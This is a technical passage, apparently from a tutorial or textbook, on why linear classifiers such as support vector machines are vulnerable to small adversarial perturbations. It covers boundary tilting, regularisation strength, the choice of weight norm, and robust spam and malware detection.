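Tanay, Andrews and Griffin deliberately tilted working classifiers in a follow-up paper, *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018). They fitted a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The pixels near the edge never contain ink, so there are directions u with u·x = 0 for every image x. Replacing the weight vector w by w + ku leaves every score unchanged but makes the vector longer, which brings the hyperplane closer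 to every image. As they raised k from 0 to 100, the test error stayed at 2.0%, but smaller and smaller changes along u were enough to flip the classifier's answers.

A similar change to the first layer of a neural network that reads house numbers left its accuracy at 92.0% but reduced the median length of a successful attack from 1.5 to 0.067. Tanay and colleagues point out that a dishonest supplier could deliver such a model and pass any contract test based on accuracy.

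Ordinary hard-margin training doesn't tilt a hyperplane along a direction in which all the training examples have the same value, because the weight vector is a sum of those examples with coefficients αᵢyᵢ that add up to zero. The hyperplane can separate an odd example only by using a direction in which that example differs at least slightly from the others, such as the second feature of the five points.

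Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, found a similar mechanism in two-layer neural networks. In their model, the informative part of the data occupies few dimensions, and small random shifts of whole clusters extend into the remaining dimensions. Training puts weight on those shifts. The network still classifies new examples correctly, but the change needed to cause an error shrinks as the number of surplus dimensions grows. Digit images have 784 pixels, but Haldar and colleagues estimate that they vary locally in only about 13 to 38 dimensions, so there may be many surplus dimensions in practice.

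### Experiments on half-images and digits

Tanay and Griffin first tried an artificial problem with images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images per class ignored the left half and gave equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker has to make a large change to bring one of these images to the hyperplane. The right half has to turn mid-grey, which changes 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each and has a Euclidean length of about 35.

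They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise while keeping the labels. No classifier can do better than chance on the noise images, so the lowest achievable error is 2.5%.

- The soft-margin classifier had a training error of 2.2% and a deviation angle of 0.032·π/2, or about 3 degrees.
- The hard-margin classifier had a training error of 0% and a deviation angle of 0.97·π/2, or about 87 degrees.

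The hard-margin classifier's average signed distance, calculated with the cosine formula, is about 5% of the nearest-centroid classifier's. The changes that altered its predictions were barely visible and looked like fine-grained noise. Its perfect training score is to be expected, because the original training set had as many images as pixels per image, and at that ratio, by Cover's formula, every labelling of points in general position is separable. The separation of the noise images did not generalize to new ones.

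The same thing happened more gradually on the 3s and 7s of MNIST. Tanay and Griffin fitted soft-margin classifiers with seven values of C from 10⁻⁵ to 10, each ten times the last. The deviation angle rose almost linearly with log C, from 0.048·π/2 (4 degrees) to 0.92·π/2 (83 degrees). Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. From C = 0.1 upwards, training error approached zero while test error rose.

The part of w at right angles to μ₊ − μ₋ was split into 27 groups of directions, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Between C = 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², most of this part lay along directions of high variance. At the best value, C = 0.01, the weight in each group was roughly proportional to the spread of the data there. At larger values, directions of low variance began to dominate, but w still had no component along directions in which the images don't vary at all.

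The early part of the tilt improved accuracy but reduced distance, so only that part involved a trade-off. The later part made both worse, so anyone who has fitted the digits with C = 10 can improve both by lowering C.

### Rescaling the features can undo the protection

Fitting an unusual example along a low-variance direction takes a large weight, so a penalty on the length of w discourages it. This protection depends on the units of the features. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.001, dividing it by 0.001 before training makes a weight of 1 on the rescaled feature equivalent to a weight of 1,000 on the original, but the penalty applies only to the weight of 1.

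Tanay and Griffin tested two common kinds of rescaling on the digits, each time choosing C for the best performance. Normalisation, which rescales every pixel separately, gave a test error of 1.2% and a deviation angle of 0.95·π/2 in the original pixel space. Whitening first rotates the data to uncorrelated directions and then rescales them to have the same variance. It gave a test error of 1.5% and a deviation angle of 1.00·π/2, which is a right angle at the reported precision.

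Normalisation and whitening both slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images. After normalisation, though, an attacker could change a digit's predicted class by altering pixels at the edge of the image, away from the digit. After whitening, a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough, so even random noise could flip decisions. This happened because rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening amplified them until they dominated the weight vector.

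Leaving a direction unscaled when its variance is below a set minimum would prevent the extreme result. Whatever the preprocessing, distances should be reported in the original units, because an attacker or a faulty sensor changes the input in those units.

### The explanation from linearity and dimension

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which gave the earlier account that Tanay and Griffin were arguing against, held that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to make a classifier brittle. If a classifier has d features and its weights have average absolute value m, changing each feature by up to ε can move the score by as much as ε||w||₁ = εmd. For fixed ε and m, this effect grows in proportion to d, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

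Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish the 3s and 7s of MNIST. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the worst direction for the classifier. They considered a shift of this size fair because the pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits.

Tanay and Griffin object that the score w·x also grows in proportion to d if the weights and pixels keep their typical values, so the ratio of the attack's effect to the score does not change. To test this, they enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about 51 times as many, by interpolating between pixels and adding a little noise. A support vector machine had an error of 2.7% at both sizes. The Euclidean length of the change that made it misclassify 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but this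 was about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions had not made the attack any less visible.

Suppose we replace every feature with k identical copies and divide its weight equally among them. All scores stay the same, and so does the sum of the absolute weights. A point's distance to the hyperplane in the largest-coordinate norm is its absolute score divided by that sum, so this distance doesn't change. The Euclidean distance grows by a factor of √k. Repeating information therefore doesn't bring the hyperplane closer to the data in either norm, and enlarging an image mostly repeats information.

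Adding many features that each carry a weak signal can make a linear classifier accurate but brittle. Suppose every feature has mean +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. A single feature is almost useless. With 10,000 of them and equal weights, the mean score in the positive class is 300 and its standard deviation is 100, so the classifier is right 99.9% of the time. But shifting every feature by 0.03 toward the other class reduces the mean score to zero. A single feature would need means of ±3 to reach the same accuracy, and an attacker would then have to shift it by about 3. High dimension makes the classifier brittle here because it allows high accuracy from individually tiny signals, which is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. The boundary is not tilted, since equal weights give the nearest-centroid classifier.

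Both accounts therefore describe real effects in linear classifiers. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), the linear explanation implies that every linear classifier is brittle. That prediction is too strong, because the half-images, which have 10,000 features, are a counterexample.

Later work has mostly tested the explanations on neural networks, where the evidence on dimension looks different. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports that when CIFAR-10 photographs were enlarged, accuracy did not depend on image size, but vulnerability grew with the square root of the number of inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes and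 found that many kinds of network were easier to attack at higher resolutions. They leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible. There is some reason to suspect the networks, because a linear classifier did not get worse on the enlarged digits, though digits are much simpler than photographs.

Linearity looks doubtful as an explanation for why neural networks are brittle. According to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), a network's response is less linear along the direction of an attack than along a random one. This doesn't affect the analysis of linear classifiers, whose response is linear in every direction. In 2018, Tanay and colleagues saw a consensus emerging around poor generalisation and too little regularisation as explanations. But in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), Machado, Silva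 and Goldschmidt listed the linear and tilting explanations with four others and found that none had unanimous support.

### Is the nearest-centroid classifier the right yardstick?

Tanay and Griffin concede that the nearest-centroid classifier can be brittle, as in the example with 10,000 weak features, and that it may not have the lowest error. To address the second problem, they choose the most accurate hyperplane, breaking ties in favor of the smallest deviation angle. A tilt up to that angle may be necessary for the highest accuracy. A classifier with a larger angle is needlessly tilted, because another hyperplane is at least as accurate and deviates less. On some problems, even the most accurate hyperplane has a large deviation angle, which their theory allows.

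A harder problem is that a larger deviation angle can go with better robust accuracy. Suppose the first feature is the label plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and the second feature is the noise alone. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the nearest-centroid classifier has w = (1, 0) and uses only the first feature. Subtracting the second feature from the first removes the noise. The resulting classifier, w = (1, −1), has a deviation angle of 45 degrees and puts every example on the correct side, at a distance of 1/√2 (about 0.71) from the boundary.

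| Euclidean budget ε | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, w = (1, 0) | 84% | 69% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy, w = (1, −1) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The tilted classifier is better up to a perturbation budget of 0.71 and useless beyond it. The deviation angle reflects only the drop in average signed distance from 1 to 0.71, not how many examples lie far below the average under w = (1, 0).

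The average signed distance also depends on the choice of norm. In the largest-coordinate norm, instead of the Euclidean norm, it is (μ₊ − μ₋)·w / (2||w||₁), and the classifier that maximises it puts all its weight on the one feature whose class means differ most. If there are many features and each is only weakly informative, this classifier would be close to guessing.

The deviation angle still helps explain why a classifier is brittle, especially when the angle is near 90 degrees and the weights lie along low-variance directions. To decide whether the tilt is worthwhile, one can also fit the nearest-centroid classifier and plot both robust-accuracy curves on held-out examples, using the norm that matters for the application. If the separating hyperplane's curve is lower at every ε, including zero, the tilt has no benefit on those examples.

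## How much training error to accept

In the five-point example, the hard-margin classifier has to classify one odd point correctly, which reduces the other four points' distance to the boundary by 95%. The soft-margin classifier trades off that loss of distance against training error, and the result depends on C, the penalty per unit of violation.

### The five points as C grows

The ordinary positives at (1, 0) and the negatives at (−1, 0) just meet the margin requirement when w₁ = 1 and b = 0. Keep those two values and let only w₂ vary. The odd positive at (−1, 0.1) then has a score of −1 + 0.1w₂ and a violation of 2 − 0.1w₂, so the soft-margin objective is

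½(1 + w₂²) + C(2 − 0.1w₂).

Raising w₂ increases the first term at a rate of w₂ and decreases the second at a rate of 0.1C. These rates are equal when w₂ = 0.1C, so for every C from ½ to 200 the solution is w = (1, 0.1C) with b = 0. At C = 200 the violation reaches zero and the line is the hard-margin one, so increasing C further does not change the solution.

| C | w | Distance of the four ordinary examples | Signed distance of the odd example | Average signed distance |
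|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.1) | 0.995 | −0.985 | 0.60 |
| 10 | (1, 1) | 0.71 | −0.64 | 0.44 |
| 100 | (1, 10) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 200 | (1, 20) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The classifier gets the odd example right only when C exceeds 100. Between C = 10 and C = 100, the ordinary examples lose 86% of their remaining distance from the line, while the number of training errors stays at one. This happens because the hinge loss depends on the size of a violation, so raising C tilts the line and shrinks the violation long before the error is removed.

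The general optimality conditions confirm that fixing w₁ and b was harmless. At a soft-margin solution, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, where

- αᵢ = 0 if yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 1;
- αᵢ = C if yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) < 1;
- αᵢ lies anywhere from 0 to C if yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) = 1.

Here α is C for the odd example, ¼ for each ordinary positive and ¼ + C/2 for each negative. These values satisfy every condition as long as ¼ + C/2 is at most C, which gives the lower limit of ½ on C.

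C therefore caps how much any one example can contribute to w. The hard-margin classifier has no cap, and on these five points it gives the odd example an α of 200, compared with ¼ for each ordinary positive.

A very low cap also causes problems. Below C = ½ the solution becomes w = (2C, 0.1C) with b = 1 − 2C, and below C = ¼ the classifier labels all five points positive because there are more positives than negatives. With classes of equal size, a small enough C puts every example at the cap. Then w is C times Σ yᵢxᵢ, which points the same way as the nearest-centroid classifier's weight vector. This is why Tanay and Griffin's classifiers for the digits deviated by only 4 degrees at the smallest C they tried. When every example is at the cap, the data barely determine the offset, so it needs checking.

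### A penalty on w as a shared budget of disturbance

Why should a short weight vector protect against changes to the inputs at all? Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, gave an exact answer for the hinge loss. Suppose an adversary may shift every training example xᵢ by some δᵢ, subject to a limit on the total:

||δ₁||_p + … + ||δ_n||_p ≤ c.

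If no hyperplane separates the training set, then for every w and b the largest total hinge loss that the adversary can cause is

c||w||_q + Σ max{0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)}.

Minimising the ordinary hinge loss plus c||w||_q is therefore the same problem as minimising the worst-case hinge loss with no penalty at all.

Shifting example i by δᵢ lowers yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) by at most ||w||_q ||δᵢ||_p, and its hinge loss can't rise by more than that. The total over all examples therefore rises by at most c||w||_q. The adversary can reach this limit by using the whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong, because that example's hinge loss rises by exactly as much as yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) falls. When no hyperplane separates the data, every choice of w and b gets at least one example wrong.

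The equivalence can fail for perfectly separated data, the case where brittleness is most puzzling. If every example has yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) above 1, the first part of any shift only lowers a score to 1, which adds no loss. The penalised loss is then an upper bound on the worst-case loss rather than equal to it, as Xu and colleagues note for kernel methods, whose transformed data are often separable.

When the data are separable, whether the worst-case and penalised problems agree depends on the adversary's budget c. The proof of their equivalence needs only one example whose score yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is at most 1, so it applies more widely than the theorem states. If c is smaller than the hard margin, any hyperplane with a margin above c reaches a worst-case loss of zero once its weights are long enough. All of these zero-loss classifiers solve the worst-case problem, whereas the penalised problem has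 the hard-margin classifier as its solution. If c is larger than the hard margin, the adversary can always cause some loss. Lengthening w beyond the point where the closest example scores 1 only increases that loss, so the best solutions keep at least one example's score at or below 1, and the two problems agree.

The usual soft-margin objective penalises ½||w||² instead of ||w||, but this only relabels the solutions. A classifier that is optimal for C is also optimal for the unsquared penalty with c = ||w||/C. On the five points, whose hard margin is 0.05, the equivalence therefore holds for every C in the table:

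| C | 1 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget c | 1.005 | 0.141 | 0.1005 | 0.1001 |

The line tilts as the budget falls towards 0.1, the distance from the odd positive to the negatives. An adversary with a larger budget could move that positive onto the negatives, so a line through the gap between them gives little protection.

*An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) reports a small experiment on real data that is consistent with this. A support vector machine for the Wine Quality data had no penalty on w, only protection against uncertain inputs. As the assumed uncertainty grew, its test accuracy changed in much the same way as that of an ordinary soft-margin classifier when C fell.

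In Xu and colleagues' model, all the training examples share one budget, c, which limits the adversary much more than separate budgets would. With 1,000 examples and c = 1, the adversary can move one example by 1, or all of them by 0.001 each. If every example had its own budget of 1, the total disturbance could reach 1,000, and so could the coefficient on ||w||. Xu and colleagues call separate budgets overly conservative, because using them means assuming that every example suffers its worst disturbance at the same time.

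That criticism is fair when the disturbance is noise in the training data. It is weaker when an attacker can alter each new input the classifier receives, and robust accuracy measures accuracy under that kind of attack. Training against a separate worst-case change to each example matches this threat more closely. A penalty with c = nε also covers separate changes of up to ε per example, because they can't add up to more than nε, but it may guard against far more than necessary.

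The equivalence also gives C a meaning independent of validation scores. Xu and colleagues suggest setting c to the expected total disturbance when the measurement noise is roughly known. They also suggest splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, to estimate the size and directions of the variation.

They explain good performance on new data in the same way, by pairing each test example with a training example of the same class within distance c. As n grows, the share of test examples that can be paired approaches 1. But to show this, they divide the input space into small cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features, so for images the argument would require an infeasible amount of data.

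### The smallest distance against the average distance

In the first table, the smallest signed distance rises with C while the average falls. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, also found these two distances moving in opposite directions during the training of a classifier that has no C. They trained a logistic regression by gradient descent to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, which a hyperplane separates perfectly. Soudry and colleagues had proved that, on separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns w towards the hard-margin direction.

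The smallest distance to the boundary rose throughout training and approached that of the hard-margin classifier. The average distance dropped sharply after the first few passes through the data and then kept falling, on both training and test images. Both trends continued after the training error reached zero. As the average distance fell, the smallest change that brought a digit to the boundary became harder to see.

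This probably has to do with where training starts. If the weights start at zero and the classes are about equal in size, the first gradient step points the weights roughly in the nearest-centroid direction. That direction has the largest average signed distance, so the average can only fall as training continues.

Wu and Yu rule out overfitting as the cause, because test error never rose. They say in one sentence of the main text that test accuracy fell, but this contradicts their argument and their appendix. They don't claim that the two distances always conflict, and symmetric data sets are counterexamples. If the odd point is removed from the five-point example, the vertical line maximises both distances for the four original points.

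I would be more careful than they are in treating the average distance from the boundary as the better indicator of robustness, because a few very distant examples can raise the average while many others lie close to the boundary. Their remedy adds a reward to the training objective for each correctly classified example's distance, but caps the reward at a set distance so that outliers don't dominate. For logistic regression, this made the average distance two to three times as large as ordinary training did. However, the cap makes the objective non-convex, so a descent algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

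Wu and Yu also tested neural networks, combining the reward with a limit on the size of each layer's weights. With ordinary training, a fully connected network for CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 54.0% on clean images and 10.0% under Euclidean attacks of size 0.4. With the reward and the limit, it had 50.4% and 35.7%. The limit alone gave 50.1% and 32.6%, so most of the improvement in robustness in this network came from limiting the weights.

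### Robustness needs a stronger penalty and longer training

The penalty that suits accuracy may be too weak for robustness. Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity, in *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, a 2019 conference paper, measured both in logistic regression with a penalty of α||w||². (This α is a penalty, so a large α corresponds to a small C.) They tried α = 0 and nine values from 0.0001 to 1 on two problems:

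- the 3s and 7s of MNIST, with about 6,000 images per class, rescaled to sizes from 10 × 10 to 36 × 36 pixels;
- two artificial Gaussian classes with 6,000 examples each, whose means differ by 1 in every feature and whose standard deviation is 2.

A sixth of each data set was set aside for testing. The examples' distances to the hyperplane were recorded and divided by √d to make them comparable across problems of different size.

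On the digits, distance was best at the largest penalties, while accuracy tended to fall as the penalty grew. Neither measure changed much with image size. Tuning α for accuracy would have produced a classifier with a rather poor distance.

For the Gaussian classes, by contrast, most penalties gave both the best accuracy and the best distance, because there are no examples near the boundary to pull the hyperplane out of place. With 784 features, the class means are 28 apart and a typical example lies about 14, or seven standard deviations, from the best hyperplane. Weak penalties did worse in high dimensions, where the training algorithm had trouble finding the optimum. With no penalty, it did not reach the optimum even under an extremely strict stopping rule.

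Distance also took much longer than accuracy to reach its final value in every case plotted. Once a classifier separates the data comfortably, the logistic loss and its slope are close to zero, so training barely moves the hyperplane, even if it could still be much further from the examples. Starting from random weights makes this worse because the initial hyperplane is usually close to the examples. In 784 dimensions, a random hyperplane through the origin lies only about 0.8 from a point of length 28, whereas the best hyperplane for that one point lies 28 away.

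Wu and Yu saw the average distance shrink with longer training. The penalty explains the apparent conflict between the two results. Megyeri and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the distance on the digits peaked during training and then declined as w grew longer. A strong enough penalty stops w from growing, and extra training then helps. Stopping early is a poor substitute for the penalty because distance usually doesn't peak when accuracy levels off.

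However, they didn't report robust accuracy at any ε, and an example's distance from the boundary doesn't show which side it is on. A heavy penalty can increase both the typical distance and the number of errors, as happens with the five points when C drops below ¼.

### Choosing C

A sweep over C can measure clean and robust accuracy directly, and for a linear classifier it costs little more than an ordinary one:

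1. Pick the norm and the ε that describe the changes the classifier will face, in the original units of the features.
2. Fit the classifier for a wide range of C, for instance every power of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10³, and let each fit run until w stops changing.
3. For each fit, read clean and robust accuracy off the signed distances of the held-out examples.
4. Plot both against C, choose C where robust accuracy at the chosen ε is highest, and read off what it costs in clean accuracy.
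5. Measure the chosen classifier again on examples that played no part in the choice.

Suppose the odd example belongs to a genuine subgroup, and that 100 held-out examples consist of 40 at (1, 0), 40 at (−1, 0) and 20 positives at (−1, 0.1). After training on the original five points, the sweep gives:

| C | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.02 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
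| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

C = 200 gives the highest clean accuracy. It is also the right choice if inputs shift by no more than 0.02, but at ε = 0.2 an attacker can make the classifier misclassify every example. With C = 1 or C = 10, clean accuracy is 20 points lower, but the attack does not reduce it further.

Now suppose the odd example was a labelling mistake with no counterpart among the held-out examples. Clean accuracy is then 100% at all four values of C, so it can't be used to choose between them, though at ε = 0.2 robust accuracy still drops from 100% to zero between C = 10 and C = 100. Such ties occur in practice, especially with little data. In *Identification of Violin Reduction via Contour Lines Classification* (2025), where the validation score for each C came from only 24 instruments, several values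 shared the best score. Taking the smallest of them was one of three tie-breaks considered. This is the sensible default for robustness, since a smaller C never gives a longer weight vector, but choosing C from the robust-accuracy curve is better than using a rule.

There is now a theoretical guarantee for choosing in this way. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, analyse a procedure that fits N candidate classifiers on one part of the data and keeps the one with the lowest worst-case error at radius ε on m held-out examples. Define a classifier's excess error as its worst-case error minus the lowest clean error any classifier could achieve. On average, the chosen classifier's excess error is at most twice that of the best candidate, plus a term of order

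(ln(2N)/m)^((1+a)/(2+a)).

The number a is larger when fewer inputs have nearly undecided labels. The result applies to candidates of any type, including hyperplanes fitted with different values of C, when changes to the input are measured by Euclidean distance. N enters through a logarithm, so using a fine grid has little effect on the guarantee. Going from 10 to 1,000 values of C multiplies ln(2N) by about 2.5. The guarantee is relative to the candidates, so if every C in the sweep gives a brittle classifier, the chosen classifier will also be brittle.

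Zhang and colleagues also compared selection by worst-case error with ordinary validation, on simulated data with 400 examples and a single feature. They used each method to choose how strongly to smooth curved classifiers. The advantage of selecting by worst-case error grew with the attack radius, and clean error under this method rose only modestly. Under ordinary validation, the share of inputs close enough to a boundary for an attack to change their predicted class rose steeply.

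Many robustness studies still choose their models by clean accuracy. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) did so in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* for their main comparison of neural networks with kernel machines, which are linear classifiers on transformed inputs. In a separate test, they varied the penalty and found that a stronger penalty could improve robustness to larger attacks on three data sets of small greyscale images, but gave no consistent benefit on photographs of house numbers. No single penalty was best for every data set and attack size. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) also warns that the best setting for clean data may not be the best under attack. A value of C taken from another problem, or from a test at another ε, is therefore only a starting point for the sweep.

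Small differences in robust accuracy between neighbouring values of C shouldn't decide the choice, because with 200 held-out examples and a robust accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. The choice of C also depends on the size of the training set, because the objective adds up violations over all the examples. Someone who chooses C with 800 training examples and then refits on 1,000 should multiply C by 0.8 to keep the same balance between violations and the length of w.

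## Choosing which norm of the weights to limit

The soft-margin classifier limits only the Euclidean length of w. The weight vectors (3, −4) and (5, 0), compared earlier, have the same length but give different protection against perturbations measured in other norms. With many features, these differences can be much larger.

Take 100 features and two classifiers that both give some input a score of 5. One has a single weight of 10 and 99 weights of zero. The other has a hundred weights of 1. Both weight vectors have length 10. Dividing the score by the dual norm gives the input's distance to each hyperplane:

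| Norm limiting the change | One weight of 10 | A hundred weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest coordinate | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.5 | 5 |

If every feature can change a little, the vector with a single nonzero weight is ten times safer than the one with its weight spread across the features. The reverse is true if the limit is on the total change. A Euclidean penalty is the same for both vectors, so it favors neither.

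If d weights have Euclidean length L, the sum of their absolute values can be anything from L to √d·L. A limit on length therefore leaves the largest-coordinate distance uncertain by a factor of √d, which is 100 for 10,000 features. A cap on each weight leaves this distance even more uncertain, since the sum can reach d times the cap. Only a limit on the sum of absolute weights bounds all three norms at the same value, because that sum is the largest of the three. However, it can still leave the distances in the other two norms much smaller than they could be.

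### Three penalties on one problem

Put a plus at (3, 2, 1) and a minus at (−3, −2, −1), so that three features indicate the class with unequal strength, and leave out the offset. Now look for the w with the smallest norm that gives the plus a score of 1 and the minus a score of −1. The answer depends on the norm:

| Norm of w kept smallest | w | Margin, largest coordinate | Margin, Euclidean | Margin, sum of absolute values |
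|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | (0.33, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Euclidean length | (0.21, 0.14, 0.07) | 2.33 | 3.74 | 4.67 |
| Largest absolute weight | (0.17, 0.17, 0.17) | 2 | 3.46 | 6 |

In each margin column, the classifier that minimises the dual norm has the largest margin. When the total change to the input is limited, a classifier that uses only the strongest feature has half the margin of one that weights all features equally.

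A penalty on the sum of absolute weights grows by the same amount for each unit of weight, whichever feature receives it, so all the weight goes to the strongest feature. On real data, a feature gets a non-zero weight only if that weight lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty, and many weights stay at exactly zero. Such a weight vector is called sparse. The squared Euclidean penalty barely grows when a weight first moves away from zero, so nearly every useful feature gets some weight. A penalty on only the largest weight doesn't grow when the smaller weights are raised to the same size, so even the weakest feature ends up with as much weight as the strongest.

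### Matching the penalty to the expected changes

- Small changes to many features at once, such as a slight error in every pixel, call for a penalty on the sum of absolute weights.
- Large changes to a few features, such as extra words in a spam message or a broken sensor, call for a cap on each weight.
- Spherical noise, which has no preferred direction, calls for the Euclidean penalty. Independent noise of standard deviation σ in every feature gives the score a standard deviation of σ||w||₂, however the weights are spread.

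The theorem of Xu and colleagues covers all three cases for the hinge loss, because it pairs a shared disturbance budget in any norm with a penalty in the dual norm. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) applied the theorem to attackers in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. Using five penalties, they trained support vector machines on spam messages, described by the presence or absence of 200 words, and on PDF files, described by counts of 114 keywords. They then simulated an attacker who knew the classifier and changed more and more features. The classifier with a penalty on its largest weight lost performance most slowly on both data sets.

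That classifier uses nearly every feature, which costs memory and processing time on a phone and makes its decisions harder to explain. As a compromise, the paper proposes the penalty

(1 − ρ)||w||₁ + ρ||w||_∞,

where ρ between 0 and 1 trades sparse weights against even ones. This version resisted the attacks reasonably well with far fewer non-zero weights.

The paper also measures how evenly a classifier spreads its weights, by ||w||₁/(d||w||_∞). With a hundred weights, the ratio is 1 if they are all equal and 0.01 if only one is non-zero. A higher ratio doesn't always mean a more robust classifier. On the PDF files, the classifier with the mixed penalty had less even weights than the standard support vector machine but resisted attacks better. Although the ratio counts every weight, only some are open to attack, because an attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't easily remove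 them without breaking the file.

For small changes to every feature, the evidence favours sparsity. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) makes the input sparse before passing it to a linear classifier, and reports that this counters perturbations with a limited largest coordinate, both in theory and on MNIST digits. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) links sparse weights in linear models to robustness against the same kind of change, but finds no such link for its Euclidean measure. The two vectors at the start of this section show why, because they have the same length even though one is as sparse as possible.

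When features can only be 0 or 1, the choice of norm also depends on how many features the attacker may change. An attacker who may change K features can move the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. This is the largest absolute weight for K = 1 and the sum of all the absolute weights for K = d. With a hundred weights of 1, the attacker can move the score less than with the single weight of 10 if K is below 10, and more if K is above 10.

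### Rescaling features changes the norm

Tanay and Griffin's whitened digits showed that rescaling the features can undo the protection of a penalty. If someone divides each feature j by sⱼ before training, a Euclidean penalty on the new weights amounts, in terms of the original weights, to a penalty on

√(s₁²w₁² + … + s_d²w_d²),

and it protects against changes whose size is √((δ₁/s₁)² + … + (δ_d/s_d)²). Standardising the features, which many people do by habit, sets each sⱼ to the feature's standard deviation. If age has a standard deviation of 10 years and income one of 20,000 euros, a budget of 0.1 then covers a shift of one year or of 2,000 euros.

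That may be reasonable for measurement errors that grow with the spread of a feature, but it describes an attacker poorly, because an attacker doesn't care how much a feature varied in the training data.

Rescaling also weakens a cap on the weights. A word that occurs in one message out of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.032. After standardisation, a cap of 1 permits a weight of about 32 on the original feature, so a spammer can move the score by about 32 by adding this one word, which is the attack that the cap should prevent.

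The same effect can be used to give each feature its own limit. If each feature is divided by the largest change it is likely to undergo, a limit of 1 on the largest coordinate of the perturbation lets every feature change by up to that amount. The matching penalty is the sum of the absolute weights on the rescaled features. A feature that is unlikely to change much can then have a large weight in its original units while adding little to the penalty.

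### Evenly spread weights in spam and malware filters

The idea of spreading the weights took hold in spam filtering. In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) proposed keeping the weights of a linear filter as even as possible, so that a spammer has to change more words to get through. The methods at that time were heuristic. One trains many classifiers on random subsets of the examples and features and averages their weights.

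Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, replaced the heuristics with an explicit cap. Their test case was Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps that uses a linear support vector machine. Each feature records whether an app contains a certain item, such as a permission request, a call to a system function or a network address. The secure version solves the soft-margin problem with one more constraint,

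lower limit ≤ wₖ ≤ upper limit for every feature k.

The data comprised 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, the researchers trained on 30,000 apps, using the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features. They chose the limits by cross-validation, scoring each by the ordinary detection rate plus a small reward for detection under simulated attack. All detection rates are measured at a 1% false-alarm rate.

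The strongest simulated attacker knows the classifier's weights and changes the features with the largest weights first. It removes features with positive weights, which indicate malware, and adds features with negative weights. It can't remove anything from the app's manifest, the file that declares the app's components and permissions.

| Classifier | Largest absolute weight | Changes that cut detection to 60% |
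|---|---|---|
| Standard support vector machine | 2.5 | 2 |
| With limits on the weights | 0.5 | 15 |

The paper calls this a roughly tenfold improvement, although going from 2 to 15 is a factor of 7.5. The averaged classifiers had a largest weight of about 1 and also failed sooner under attack than the capped one. Without an attack, averaging gave the best detection rate, above 96%, and the capped classifier was only slightly worse than the standard one.

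The standard classifier was vulnerable partly because it gave large weights to rare features. For example, a request for permission to use the phone's stored credentials appeared in only 0.05% of the malware. By the paper's estimate, the attack has a 66% chance of adding this request to a malicious app when it targets the standard classifier, and a less than 0.03% chance when it targets the capped one.

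A cap can't help once the attacker changes so many features that a malicious app has the same feature values as a harmless one. No classifier can then separate the two, as Demontis and colleagues acknowledge. The remedy is to find features that are harder to alter.

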